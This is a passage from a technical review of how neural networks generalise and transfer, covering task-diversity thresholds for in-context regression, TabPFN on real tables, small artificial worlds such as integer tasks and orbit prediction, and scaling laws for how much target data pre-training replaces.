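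Adding layers to the small transformer, or widening it, raised the number of tasks it needed in order to generalise, though widening the 8-layer transformer made no difference. Larger networks can probably store more tasks, and so generalise only when trained on more of them. Weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero during training, lowered the number of tasks needed but also made the transformer less accurate.

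### Memorising and generalising predictors

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, use a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity to explain why a transformer would settle on a predictor that does worse on its training data. They call the known-task average a memorising predictor and ridge regression a generalising one, and they define similar pairs for two other problems. In one, the transformer has to estimate the mix of colours in an urn from a sample of balls. In the other, it has to label a noisy item using labelled items in the prompt.

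In all three problems, transformers trained on few tasks behaved like the memorising predictor and those trained on many behaved like the generalising one. At intermediate numbers, they generalised early in training and memorised later. Wurgaft and colleagues model the transformer's output as a mixture of the two predictors. The logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

η = γ·N^(1−α)·ΔL − log 2·(K_mem^β − K_gen^β)

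N is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's error is on the training tasks. K_mem and K_gen are the two predictors' complexities, which the team estimated by compressing the code and data needed to run each predictor. The memorising predictor has to store every task, so its complexity grows with M. The team found the constants α, β and γ by fitting the formula to a transformer's outputs.

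Early in training, N is small, so the complexity term outweighs the accuracy term and the model uses the simpler predictor, which generalises. As N grows, the accuracy term becomes relatively larger, and the model switches to memorising when η passes zero. More tasks delay this switch by making memorising more complex and reducing its advantage in accuracy. For example, if α is 0.5 and additional tasks double the complexity term and halve ΔL, N^0.5 must be four times as large before the switch, so training must last sixteen times as long.

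With only three fitted constants per setting, the formula closely matched the transformers' outputs, including under training conditions left out of the fit. In regression it explained 97% of the variation on average. Wider networks memorised more, and the formula captured this with a smaller fitted penalty on complexity. The close fit doesn't prove that transformers weigh simplicity in this way. The formula allows for only two predictors, and Wurgaft and colleagues tested it on prompts from the training tasks, not new ones.

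They also dispute part of the earlier result. Raventós and colleagues found that, above the threshold number of tasks, more training only made a transformer generalise better. In the urn problem, however, even transformers trained on many tasks kept drifting slowly towards memorising. If this drift is universal, the threshold depends on how long the transformer is trained.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) supports a fixed threshold in a different problem, learning Markov chains, which are sequences where the chance of each next symbol depends only on the current one. It finds that the time a transformer needs to memorise its training chains grows as 1/(K* − K)², where K is the number of chains and K* is about 7,000. By this formula, memorising 6,300 chains takes 25 times as long as memorising 3,500, and the time becomes infinite at 7,000. A separate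 extrapolation puts the limit near 5,000. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) finds a similar split in a model simple enough to analyse mathematically, where the error on new tasks rises during training if there are few training tasks and falls steadily if there are many. Whether regression has a permanent threshold is still unknown, but the answer matters little in practice if the switch to memorising would take longer than any feasible training run.

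### Beyond the training distribution

In all these regression experiments, the new tasks come from the same family as the training tasks. Each is a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights drawn from the same normal distribution. A transformer above the threshold has learned to do linear regression, but these experiments don't test whether it could learn another kind of rule. More recent studies have used test tasks that differ more from the training tasks to find out where generalisation stops.

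Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied how widely the training tasks differ instead of how many there are. Their tasks are lists of ten weights, which they treat as points on a sphere. They trained each transformer on a cap of the sphere, made up of the tasks within a certain angle of one pole, and tested it on the whole sphere. Transformers trained on a cap of less than about 120° did well inside the cap and badly outside it. Above that angle, they did about equally well everywhere. With noisy answers, the change came at about 135°.

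An ideal learner that believed all tasks lay inside the cap would never choose one outside it, so these transformers again did better on new tasks than their training data justified. But in ten dimensions a 120° cap covers 94% of the sphere and a 135° cap covers more than 99%, so the region they generalised to was very small, though far from the pole.

With only a few examples in the prompt, transformers trained on narrow caps beat ordinary least squares on tasks inside the cap, because they had already learned the approximate range of the weights during training.

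Goddard and colleagues then trained 480 transformers, varying the cap size and the number of tasks (from 4 to 2,048). With too few tasks, the transformers failed on new tasks even inside the cap. With many tasks from a narrow cap, they solved new tasks inside it but not outside. They succeeded on the whole sphere only when trained on many tasks from a wide cap.

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, define diversity by the directions that the training tasks use. In their experiments, each input has 20 numbers. Half of the training tasks use only one set of five directions, and the other half use only another set of five. Tasks that mix the two sets have zero probability in training, apart from a tiny amount of added variation that the proof shrinks to zero. Kwon and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer, with one layer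 of linear attention, still solves any such mixture. With long enough prompts in training and testing, its error falls to σ², the variance of the noise, which is the lowest error any predictor can achieve.

The same transformer fails on tasks that leave the ten directions covered in training. If the test tasks tilt out of them by an angle θ, the error is

q·sin²θ + σ²

where q is the number of covered directions, here ten. A tilt of 30° adds 2.5 to the error. A tilt of 90° adds 10, which is no better than always answering zero. More examples in the prompt don't reduce this error. The linear theory of shared features has a similar blind spot for unused directions, but there a learner could recover by training on enough target data. Kwon and colleagues found the same pattern of success and failure in a 6-layer transformer with ordinary attention.

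Training on tasks that span every dimension isn't always enough, though. The tasks in even a 15° cap span all ten dimensions, yet the transformers that Goddard and colleagues trained on narrow caps failed on tasks outside them. The theorem assumes linear attention and tasks centred on zero, whereas the tasks in a narrow cap all point in much the same direction, which an ordinary transformer can learn to rely on.

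The size of the coefficients can also limit transfer. *SSA* (2025) reports tests of transformers trained on linear functions whose coefficients came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Error rose sharply in every architecture tested when the test functions came from wider distributions. Least squares works as well on steep lines as on shallow ones, so these transformers had learned something that resembles it only within the training range. Goddard and colleagues found that transformers trained on caps of at least 45° could handle weights smaller than those in training.

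Kwon and colleagues also tested transformers on curves. A transformer trained on multiples of a single cosine wave failed on curves that contained other waves. Another, trained on multiples of three different waves with only one wave per prompt, could fit mixtures of all three, which is an example of compositional generalisation. The results were similar for Hermite polynomials, another standard set of functions for building curves. In both cases, the transformers could fit new curves that combined functions they had trained on, but did poorly on curves that needed other functions.

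### TabPFN: from synthetic tables to real ones

TabPFN applies the same idea to practical prediction problems. It is a transformer that predicts the missing values in one column of a table, such as whether each patient has a disease. The rows where the value is known serve as the examples in its prompt. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) pre-trained the second version on about 100 million tables, all synthetic, with each table as a separate task.

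To make each table, a program draws a random causal graph. It feeds random numbers into the variables at the start of the graph and passes them along the arrows from cause to effect. Each arrow transforms them, for instance with a small neural network or a decision tree, and adds noise. The program then picks some variables as the columns of the table and one as the answer. It may also distort or delete some values, as happens in real data. TabPFN receives the table with some answers hidden and learns to predict them. The network passes information first between cells in the same row and then between cells in the same column, so the order of rows and columns doesn't matter.

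Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. On the 29 classification datasets, it took 2.8 seconds on average and outperformed the strongest other methods, even after those were tuned for four hours. TabPFN averaged 0.939 with default settings, on a scale where the best method on each dataset scores 1 and the worst 0. CatBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, averaged 0.752 with default settings and 0.822 after tuning. Given half the training rows, TabPFN matched the next best method given all of them.

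That last result is close to a measure of effective data transferred, but it compares the transformer with a different kind of model, not with the same transformer trained from scratch. Because the pre-training tables are synthetic, real test data can't leak into them. The test is also harder than the regression experiments, because no real table came from the program that made the training tables. But nobody has measured how much real tables differ from the synthetic ones, and Hollmann and colleagues chose the program's settings to cover the situations they expected in practice.

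A later version, *TabPFN-3* (Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2026), accepts tables of up to a million rows and is still pre-trained only on synthetic data. In *Beyond IID*, Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN, compared 11 methods on 142 real datasets. Pre-trained table models clearly won on half of the datasets and tied with the best conventional method on another 20%. They fell behind on tables with more than 100,000 rows, where a conventional method has plenty of target data and pre-training has less to add.

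They also fell behind on grouped data, where the rows to predict come from a group that is absent from the examples, such as a new hospital or country, so the examples in the prompt are a poor guide to the target. After Purucker and colleagues accounted for table size, data that changes over time was no longer a significant weakness. On medical data, *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* reports a tie.

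In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine pre-trained table models on three datasets with a known shift between the examples and the test cases. In one, the models saw examples of voters from other regions and then made predictions about voters in the southern United States. Accuracy generally fell, with gaps of 0.003 to 0.060 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study didn't include a model trained from scratch for comparison, so it can't show whether pre-training reduced the drop. Loza and colleagues also conclude that pre-training on real tables gives no extra robustness, but they count TabPFN's second and third versions as trained on real data, which contradicts the developers' descriptions.

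*TabPFN-3.5* (Prior Labs, 2026) describes the latest version, released in September 2026, which accepts up to a million rows and 6,000 columns. Its pre-training now includes synthetic tables in which the rows to predict come from a different group than the examples. On grouped tables with up to 100,000 rows, it now matches the best conventional methods, but tuned conventional neural networks still do better on grouped data when larger tables are included. This result would be expected if coverage in pre-training determines what transfers. But Prior Labs also made the network about four times larger, changed how it encodes each cell, and gave it each row's group in some of the grouped tests, so the new synthetic tables may not explain all of the improvement.

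## Experiments in small artificial worlds: which tasks help which

The tasks in the regression experiments all have the same form. Real pre-training data mixes many kinds of task, most of which have little to do with the target. Experimenters build small artificial worlds in which different tasks involve the same objects, then add or remove tasks to find out which ones matter.

### Integers and the predecessor task

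Meng and colleagues, whose permutation experiment illustrated the problem of tuning, also built an artificial world of whole numbers. Its sixteen pre-training tasks include finding a number's successor (n + 1), addition, multiplication and finding the greatest common divisor. They held out four other tasks: finding the predecessor (n − 1), finding the least common multiple, modular addition (adding, then taking a remainder) and sorting a list. They pre-trained small four-layer transformers on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 tasks for the same number of steps, with three runs for each number of tasks.

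The experiments used three measures. The first is accuracy, the share of answers that are exactly right. The second is accuracy on a held-out task after fine-tuning on twenty examples. The third is a linear probe, which freezes the network and fits a weighted sum of its internal features to predict the answers to a held-out task. A probe scores 1 if its predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always predicting the average answer. A high score shows that the features contain the information in a simple form, but the network may not use it. Fitting a probe can also take thousands of labelled examples, so a high score doesn't imply that the network can learn the task from a few.

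The predecessor task gave the clearest result:

| Pre-training | Accuracy after 20 examples of predecessor |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 4 tasks, without successor | 0.3% |
| 8 tasks, with successor | 72% |
| The same 8 tasks minus successor | 17% |
| 16 tasks, with successor and subtraction | 21% |
| 16 tasks, trained for twice as long | 36% |

Removing one related task, successor, eliminated most of the gain. The other seven tasks each got more practice as a result, about 183,000 examples instead of 160,000, so a lack of practice on them can't explain the drop. This supports the view that diverse pre-training works by including a task closely related to the target. The team did not run the opposite test, adding successor to the four tasks that lacked it. The runs also varied a lot, with standard deviations of 11 points with all eight tasks and 13 points without successor.

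Sixteen tasks did worse than eight, even though they included a second related task, subtraction. This was partly because each task got half as much practice, but doubling the training to make up for it recovered only 15 of the 51 points. The network may have been too small to learn all sixteen tasks well. Its accuracy on addition fell from 86% with eight tasks to 35% with sixteen at the original training length. High diversity can also make later learning harder, as Seth and colleagues found in their simulated grid world.

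On the other held-out tasks, the eight-task network scored 8% on modular addition, 0.9% on least common multiple and 0% on sorting after twenty examples. Sorting stayed below 1% even after a hundred. The least common multiple of two numbers is their product divided by their greatest common divisor, and the world's pre-training tasks include both multiplication and greatest common divisor. But the networks learned multiplication poorly, so they may have lacked one of the skills they needed to combine.

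The skill that did transfer was also narrow. Training used numbers of up to five digits. With numbers of seven to ten digits, the networks scored zero on successor, addition, subtraction and multiplication, whatever the mix of tasks. So they had not learned a general procedure for counting up by one.

Probe scores on held-out integer tasks rose from 0.20 with one pre-training task to 0.37 with sixteen. The sixteen-task network had the richest features by this measure, but it learned the predecessor task much less well than the eight-task network. A multilayer perceptron, a simpler type of network, showed no such rise.

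### A fair baseline needs its own learning rate

The permutation world has 32 properties, such as the number of descents, which are places where a number is followed by a smaller one. The ordering 3, 1, 4, 2 has two. Meng and colleagues pre-trained networks on up to sixteen properties and tested them on the other sixteen. With no target examples, the networks pre-trained on sixteen properties were right 17% of the time, compared with 33% for always giving the most common answer. Probe scores rose from 0.21 with one property to 0.30 with sixteen, but an untrained network scored 0.215.

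After fine-tuning on twenty examples, accuracy rose with the diversity of pre-training, from 17% with one property to 34% with sixteen. Randomly initialised networks also reached 34%, but the team had fine-tuned them at a learning rate thirty times higher. At equal rates, pre-trained networks led random ones by 11.7 points at the low rate and 3.0 at the high one, as noted above.

A pre-trained network may need only small adjustments, while a random network's weights have to change much more, and they can't change far in 200 steps at a low learning rate. At the low rate, the random network must have scored about 22%, which is 12 points below its score at the high rate. The pre-trained network would score about 37% at the high rate. With each network at its better rate, pre-training gains about 3 points. This rough estimate mixes validation and test scores and covers only two rates, but it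 shows why using the same learning rate for both networks isn't necessarily fair. A fair comparison tunes each network separately and uses the best result for each.

Meng and colleagues have not yet repeated the integer test at several rates. The successor result is less vulnerable to this problem, because it compares two pre-trained networks.

### Learning to handle longer inputs from a related task

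Training on related tasks can also extend a skill to longer inputs. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers simultaneously on a main task with short inputs and a related task with longer ones. The main task was to add numbers of up to 16 digits, written in reverse. Transformers trained only on this task failed on longer numbers. When they were also trained on two parts of addition (adding without carrying, and marking where carries occur) with numbers of up to 32 digits, some could add the longer numbers too.

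To check that long inputs alone weren't responsible, Cai and colleagues replaced the related tasks with copying the first number, and the benefit disappeared. Similarly, learning to reverse long strings of text did not help a transformer copy them. They also found preliminary evidence that transfer is greater when two tasks use the same attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions. However, with the same data, some random starting weights led to good transfer and others to little.

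The team also fine-tuned a small language model, SmolLM-360M, from checkpoints saved at different stages of its pre-training. After fine-tuning, later checkpoints handled longer sums and mazes better, although the model had almost no success at the addition task beforehand. Pre-training on general text can therefore help with a task that the model can't yet do. But the pre-training data included computer code and may have contained closely related tasks, a possibility that the experiments in artificial worlds rule out.

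A task that a network learns easily may not help it with others. Rubin (2026), in *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code*, kept 70% of the pre-training data as ordinary Python code and varied the rest among programming instructions and 27 synthetic tasks. The network got measurably better at 14 of these tasks when it was given more data on them. But ranking the data by this improvement gave a different order from ranking it by how much it helped with the target, code. Synthetic tasks helped only as a limited share of a mixture of mostly data close to the target.

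### Testing for a world model by fine-tuning

The theorems on causal models leave open whether a network that only predicts has learned the structure behind its data. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this called the inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some answers over others when the examples don't determine which is right. If a network has learned a world's structure, it should generalise from a few examples in ways that fit that structure.

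In the simplest case, a walker starts at position 1 on a line of five positions. Each symbol in a sequence moves it right, moves it left or leaves it where it is. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2, so they lead to the same state. After pre-training a network to predict the next symbol, the experimenters do the following:

1. They assign a random label, 0 or 1, to each position and use it to label 100 sequences.
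2. They fine-tune a copy of the network on these examples and record its predictions for new sequences.
3. They repeat this for 100 sets of labels, starting from the original network each time.
4. They compare the predictions for pairs of new sequences across all the copies.

The network should always make the same prediction for sequences that end at the same position, and should often make different predictions for sequences that end at different positions, because their labels are independent. The probe gives each requirement a score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both scores are necessary because a network that always predicts the label 1 meets the first requirement perfectly but fails the second.

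All the pre-trained networks predicted legal moves for the walker every time, but the transformer scored only 0.48 for treating the same position alike and 0.68 for telling different positions apart. Without pre-training, it scored 0.27 and 0.74. A pre-trained LSTM, an older type of network that updates a memory after each symbol, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

Vafa and colleagues also tested networks trained on moves in the board game Othello, where the state is the arrangement of pieces. Pre-training left the transformer's first score at about 0.70 but lowered the second from 0.84 to 0.62. The network tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. Predicting legal moves doesn't require telling such boards apart, so pre-training did little to teach the network to distinguish them.

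Pre-training still helped. When the team trained the networks to say which player had more pieces on the board, the pre-trained transformer was right 96% of the time and one trained from scratch 75%. Networks with better probe scores generally did better on such new questions, with correlations from 0.46 to 0.97, but the team compared only a handful of networks. A network with a poor probe score therefore hasn't fully learned the proposed structure, but it may have learned a useful part of it.

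### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

The best-known use of the probe concerns planetary orbits. Kepler described them as ellipses, and Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applies to other problems. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns the law behind them. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each written as a sequence of positions. The transformer's predictions for new systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

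They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, using 1% of the true values. Its predictions for the rest were poor, and many did not point towards the sun. In a larger test, they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of systems, and none was Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance.

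The team ran the same search on a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities and averaged the two most similar labelled cases. The search recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the force data was sufficient for a learner given the right quantities. The network had the harder task of inferring the masses from the motion, but it could have learned their effect from the two labelled points the team included from each test orbit. The test shows that the network did not learn Newton's law. Its main gap is that the team did not compare the network with a transformer trained from scratch, so it does not show whether pre-training helped the network predict forces.

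In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned this only roughly. A linear probe recovered the coordinates with a score of 0.86, which they consider too inaccurate for calculating distances and forces.

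They trained new transformers on continuous coordinates and added noise to prevent errors from building up. When these networks received 100 past positions, probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). When they received only two positions, the result reversed, with 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they give the planet's location and how fast it is moving. With a longer history, the network can fit a curve and continue it, which gave more accurate predictions.

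This is good evidence that a network can predict accurately with either kind of knowledge, and that its design affects which kind it learns. But it doesn't fully answer Vafa and colleagues. Liu and colleagues used a single sun of constant mass, so the force depended only on position. They also used linear probes instead of fine-tuning the networks on forces, so they did not test whether the networks could use this knowledge for a new task.

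Christou, Kar and colleagues ran that test in *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026), with coordinates still divided into bins. They gave each network 25 force values per orbit and measured how well its predicted directions matched the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is a right angle. An ordinary network averaged 0.34 over sixteen cases. A network that used positions relative to the star and also trained on predicting how its own features would change reached 0.54. This suggests design matters, but the result comes from a single pre-training run and is still far from Newton's law.

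Networks that predicted orbits better did not reliably learn forces better. When Christou and colleagues also trained networks to report angular momentum, a quantity that stays constant along an orbit, the average error in predicting orbits fell by 84% over five runs, but the match with the true force directions stayed at 0.29.

Changing the environment caused a further failure. All these networks had trained on systems with one planet. When the team added a second planet that had no effect on the first, the network using relative positions predicted the first planet's path no better than a forecast that the planet would stand still.

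### Whether different tasks lead to the same representation

If several tasks depend on one underlying world, networks trained on different tasks might come to represent that world in the same way. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested this by training small transformers on questions and answers about the positions of 5,075 real cities on a flat map. The training data identified each city by a random number and never included its coordinates. There were seven kinds of question, such as the distance between two cities, the angle formed by three, or whether two lines between cities cross.

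Park compared networks using centred kernel alignment, a 0-to-1 measure of how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs. Networks trained on a single task arranged the cities quite differently from one another. Networks trained on two or three tasks were much more alike, scoring about 0.85 in the later layers, even when they had no task in common. Each network trained on 42 million examples in total, so longer training can't explain the difference, although networks with more tasks saw fewer repeated examples.

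Training on several tasks also made a hard one learnable. No network learned the line-crossing task when trained on it alone, but every network learned it when also trained on any of the other six tasks. The other task may have led the network to learn where the cities were, which it could then use to decide whether lines crossed.

Meng and colleagues found weaker agreement between networks in the permutation world. Networks trained on two mathematically related properties had an average similarity of 0.14, compared with 0.09 for other pairs. When each network trained on four properties, networks with more related properties between them were not consistently more alike. Agreement may be weaker here because Park's tasks all depend on the same two coordinates, whereas each permutation property depends on a different aspect of the ordering.

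Park also tested whether a shared representation makes it easier to learn something new. He took a network that had learned all seven tasks, fine-tuned it on one kind of question about 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, and tested it on the other kinds. Fine-tuning on angles helped with all the other tasks, but fine-tuning on distances helped with none. Combining distance with a second task often gave worse results than the second task alone. When fine-tuning included distances, probes trained on the original cities misplaced the new ones by nearly ten times as much as when it didn't.

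A network that saw the new cities from the start of pre-training placed them as accurately as any others, so the failure came from fine-tuning rather than from the cities' location. Fine-tuning can store new facts separately even when the network already has a good map. When trained alone, the distance task had also produced the representation least like those of the other tasks, so comparing representations might help predict which tasks will interfere. But distance was the only task of its kind in the study, and Park did not test whether changing its representation would remove the harm.

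## How much target data pre-training replaces

After pre-training on eight integer tasks, a small network could learn the predecessor task from twenty examples, but its accuracy doesn't show how many more examples it would have needed without pre-training. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured this number for language models in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021). They called it effective data transferred and found a simple formula for it.

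### Reading the saving off a curve

The team trained some transformers from scratch on Python code, the target data. It pre-trained others of the same sizes on English text, or on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages, and then fine-tuned them on Python. Model size and the amount of Python each varied about ten-thousandfold.

The team scored every model by its loss on held-out Python code. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and one that predicts perfectly has a loss of zero.

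Finding the effective data transferred takes three steps:

1. Fine-tune a pre-trained model on D_F characters of Python and record its loss.
2. Find how many characters a from-scratch model of the same size needs to reach that loss, interpolating between the amounts tested. Call this D_E.
3. Subtract the Python that the pre-trained model used: D_T = D_E − D_F.

For a model with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters, the team read off its graph that D_T was about 1,000 times D_F.

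### The formula and two worked cases

One formula fitted most of the results:

D_T = k · (D_F)^α · N^β

D_T is the effective data transferred and D_F the target data, both in characters. N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and the positions of tokens. The exponent α sets how fast the transferred data grows with the target data, β sets how fast it grows with model size, and k is a constant. The fits gave these values:

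| Pre-training data | k | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half text, half non-Python code | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

For the 40-million-parameter model pre-trained on text, 300,000^0.18 is about 9.7 and 40,000,000^0.38 is about 774. Their product times 19,000 is about 140 million characters, so pre-training in effect multiplied the target data by about 470. This multiplier is half the one the team read off the graph, so the formula can be wrong by a factor of two for a single model even though it fits the overall trend well.

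The multiplier depends heavily on how much target data there is. Ten times as much Python raises D_T by a factor of only 10^0.18, or 1.5, so the multiplier falls to about 70. The same calculation for both kinds of pre-training gives:

| Pre-training data | Target characters | Effective data transferred | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 300,000 | 140 million | 470 |
| Text | 3 million | 215 million | 70 |
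| Text and other code | 300,000 | 550 million | 1,800 |
| Text and other code | 3 million | 680 million | 230 |

Swapping half the text for code in other programming languages let pre-training replace nearly four times as much Python when models were fine-tuned on 300,000 characters, and about three times as much at 3 million. But text alone already replaced a lot of Python, which is hard to explain if pre-training helps only when it includes data closely related to the target. Hernandez and colleagues considered the gain from other programming languages modest, and advised training on the target data itself when there is enough of it.

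"Scaling Laws for Transfer" interprets a small α, the exponent on the amount of target data, as a sign that the pre-training data is close to the target. A small α also means that extra target data adds little to D_T, the amount of target data that pre-training replaces. With text pre-training, a tenfold larger model raises D_T about as much as a hundredfold more Python data. With the mixed data, matching the effect of a tenfold larger model would take about nine thousand times more Python data.

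Some of the gain might come from Python already in the pre-training text. With no fine-tuning, the larger text-trained models did about as well as models trained from scratch on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text. To test this, the team added that much Python to the pre-training data. If the text had already contained 0.3% Python, the equivalent amount of from-scratch training data should have doubled. It rose 4.5-fold, and the team concluded that most of the gain was real transfer. However, less than 0.1% Python in the original text would also produce both results if each character of Python mixed into text is worth 3.5 characters of Python used alone.

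The formula also implies that a text-trained model as large as GPT-3 that has seen one character of Python would match a from-scratch model trained on 370 million characters. Hernandez and colleagues called this estimate speculative because it extrapolates the fit by a factor of 100 in model size and 100,000 in data.

### Ossification

Pre-training made models with about a million parameters worse once they had more than about 100 million characters of Python to train on. Beyond that point, the same models reached a lower loss when trained from scratch. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification, suggesting that pre-training can set the weights in a way that is hard to undo with later training. They also estimated how much data a model trained from scratch needs to get within about 1% of the loss it would reach with unlimited data. Even with 10 or 100 times that amount, small pre-trained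 models did not catch up with those trained from scratch.

The formula can't describe this kind of negative transfer, because k · (D_F)^α · N^β is always positive. The team fitted it only to results where the target data was at most a tenth of the "plentiful" amount. Beyond that, the fit broke down for models pre-trained on the mix of text and code, and less severely for those pre-trained on text.

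The linear theory of shared features predicts a similar pattern. By the bounds in the earlier example with ten shared features, the multiplier falls from 50 with 100 target examples to about 9 with 1,000, and the learner trained from scratch does better beyond 9,900 examples. In this theory, the pattern arises because the pre-trained learner can't correct its frozen representation. The Python models could adjust all their weights, so their failure needs another explanation.

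Poor tuning may explain part of the harm. Hernandez and colleagues used settings from earlier work on training language models from scratch. They tried other learning rates for a few fine-tuning runs, but those were for larger models with little data, not for the small models with plentiful data that ossified. The permutation experiment by Meng and colleagues showed that a learning rate that suits one starting point can suit another poorly. Hernandez and colleagues acknowledged that better tuning might have removed the harm.

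Later work found that longer pre-training can hurt performance after fine-tuning, even when the learning rate is tuned. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned successive checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, choosing the best learning rate for each. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving with more pre-training. But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the version pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the version pre-trained on 2.3 trillion. A 7-billion-parameter model showed no such loss up to 3 trillion tokens.

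The study's explanation is almost the opposite of ossification. In small models, random weight changes of a fixed size did more damage after longer pre-training, so fine-tuning may erase more of what a heavily pre-trained model has learned. The study compares long pre-training with longer pre-training, so it does not show that either is worse than no pre-training.

### The transfer gap

Hernandez and colleagues did not vary the amount of pre-training. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, did, using a language model with 2.8 billion parameters saved at 15 points during its pre-training. Barnett fine-tuned each saved version on ten amounts of data from each of five sources, for 750 runs in all, and fitted a formula from earlier work on images:

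L = (A · p^(−a) + G) · f^(−b) + E

L is the loss on the target after p steps of pre-training, followed by fine-tuning on f tokens of target data. The pre-training term, A · p^(−a), shrinks towards zero as pre-training continues. The fine-tuning term, f^(−b), shrinks as target data accumulates. E is the loss that remains with unlimited target data. G is the transfer gap, which more pre-training can't remove, but more target data reduces its effect because the fine-tuning term multiplies it.

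| Target data | Transfer gap G | Exponent b | Remaining loss E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented biographies | 2.57 | 0.123 | 0.54 |
| Statistics textbook | 1.31 | 0.126 | 1.37 |
| Company emails | 0.60 | 0.159 | 1.37 |
| Cat genome | 0.55 | 0.228 | 2.68 |
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.17 | 0.059 | 1.76 |

When the gap is large, money is better spent on target data than on further pre-training. For the biographies, which describe people in a made-up world, the pre-training term had fallen to about 0.05 by the end of pre-training, while the gap was 2.57. By the fitted formula, unlimited further pre-training would lower the loss by only 0.03 for a model with 100 tokens of target data, while increasing the target data to 1,000 tokens would lower it by 0.37. For the mathematics papers, unlimited pre-training would lower the loss by 0.03, slightly more than the 0.02 from the same increase in target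 data.

Two kinds of data can have a small gap without being close. The cat genome has a smaller gap than the emails, although the pre-training data included the emails. Barnett attributes this to the genome being nearly unpredictable to the model, as its high E suggests, which leaves little to learn from any source. In the extreme case of random digits, a model could reach the best possible loss almost at once, and the gap would be tiny.

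The amounts of target data were also very small, from 10 to 1,100 tokens, or at most a page or two of text. Hernandez and colleagues used at least 100,000 tokens, so the two studies' ranges don't overlap. Barnett's study also had no from-scratch baseline, because the earliest saved version of the model had already trained on about 500 million tokens. A baseline can be calculated from the formula by setting p to 1, its value for no pre-training, but the results are unrealistic. With almost no target data, the predicted loss for the biographies is about 288, while guessing at random among 50,000 tokens would give only 10.8. The implied data multiplier is about 4 × 10¹⁶. The formula is useful for comparing more pre-training with more target data near the amounts tested, but not for estimating how much data pre-training has saved.

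### Images and mixtures of data

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning*, fitted a formula for image classifiers with 2.5 to 38 million parameters. They varied the amounts of pre-training and target data from 5% to 100% of the full sets. Their formula adds the effects instead of multiplying them:

error = E + P^(−a)/λ₁ + N^(−b)/λ₂ + F^(−c)/λ₃

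P is the number of pre-training images, N the model's size, F the number of target images, and E the error that remains when all three are unlimited. The other letters are fitted constants. For a target with 100 categories of photographs, a was 0.62 and c was 0.38, so the pre-training term shrank faster than the target-data term as the number of images grew. Yang and colleagues concluded that pre-training data had the largest effect on the results. The pre-training and target photographs both came from ImageNet, so the comparison favours pre-training.

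Under the additive form, an extra target image reduces error by the same amount, however much pre-training came before it. In Barnett's formula, more pre-training leaves less error for target data to correct. In the formula of Hernandez and colleagues, pre-training multiplies the value of the target data, but the multiplier shrinks as target data grows. The three formulas differ on how pre-training and target data interact, and we can't tell from these studies which is right because they used different data, models and ranges.

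Some of the fitted values for images are also implausible. For CIFAR10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, the exponent for pre-training data was 10.1 when Yang and colleagues measured error. With that exponent, doubling the pre-training data would shrink that term more than a thousandfold. When they measured loss on the same target, the exponent was 0.67. More likely, the data were not enough to determine the exponent.

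The team also tested distillation, here using a smaller trained model to guide a larger one. This helped when pre-training data was scarce but hurt when it was plentiful, perhaps because the small model could not represent everything in a large dataset.

Researchers have since turned to mixtures of pre-training data. A data-mixing law is a formula that predicts the loss on each kind of data from the proportions of the mixture, the model's size and the total amount of training. Researchers usually fit the formula to the losses of small models trained on many mixtures, then use it to choose the mixture for a large model (*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, 2026).

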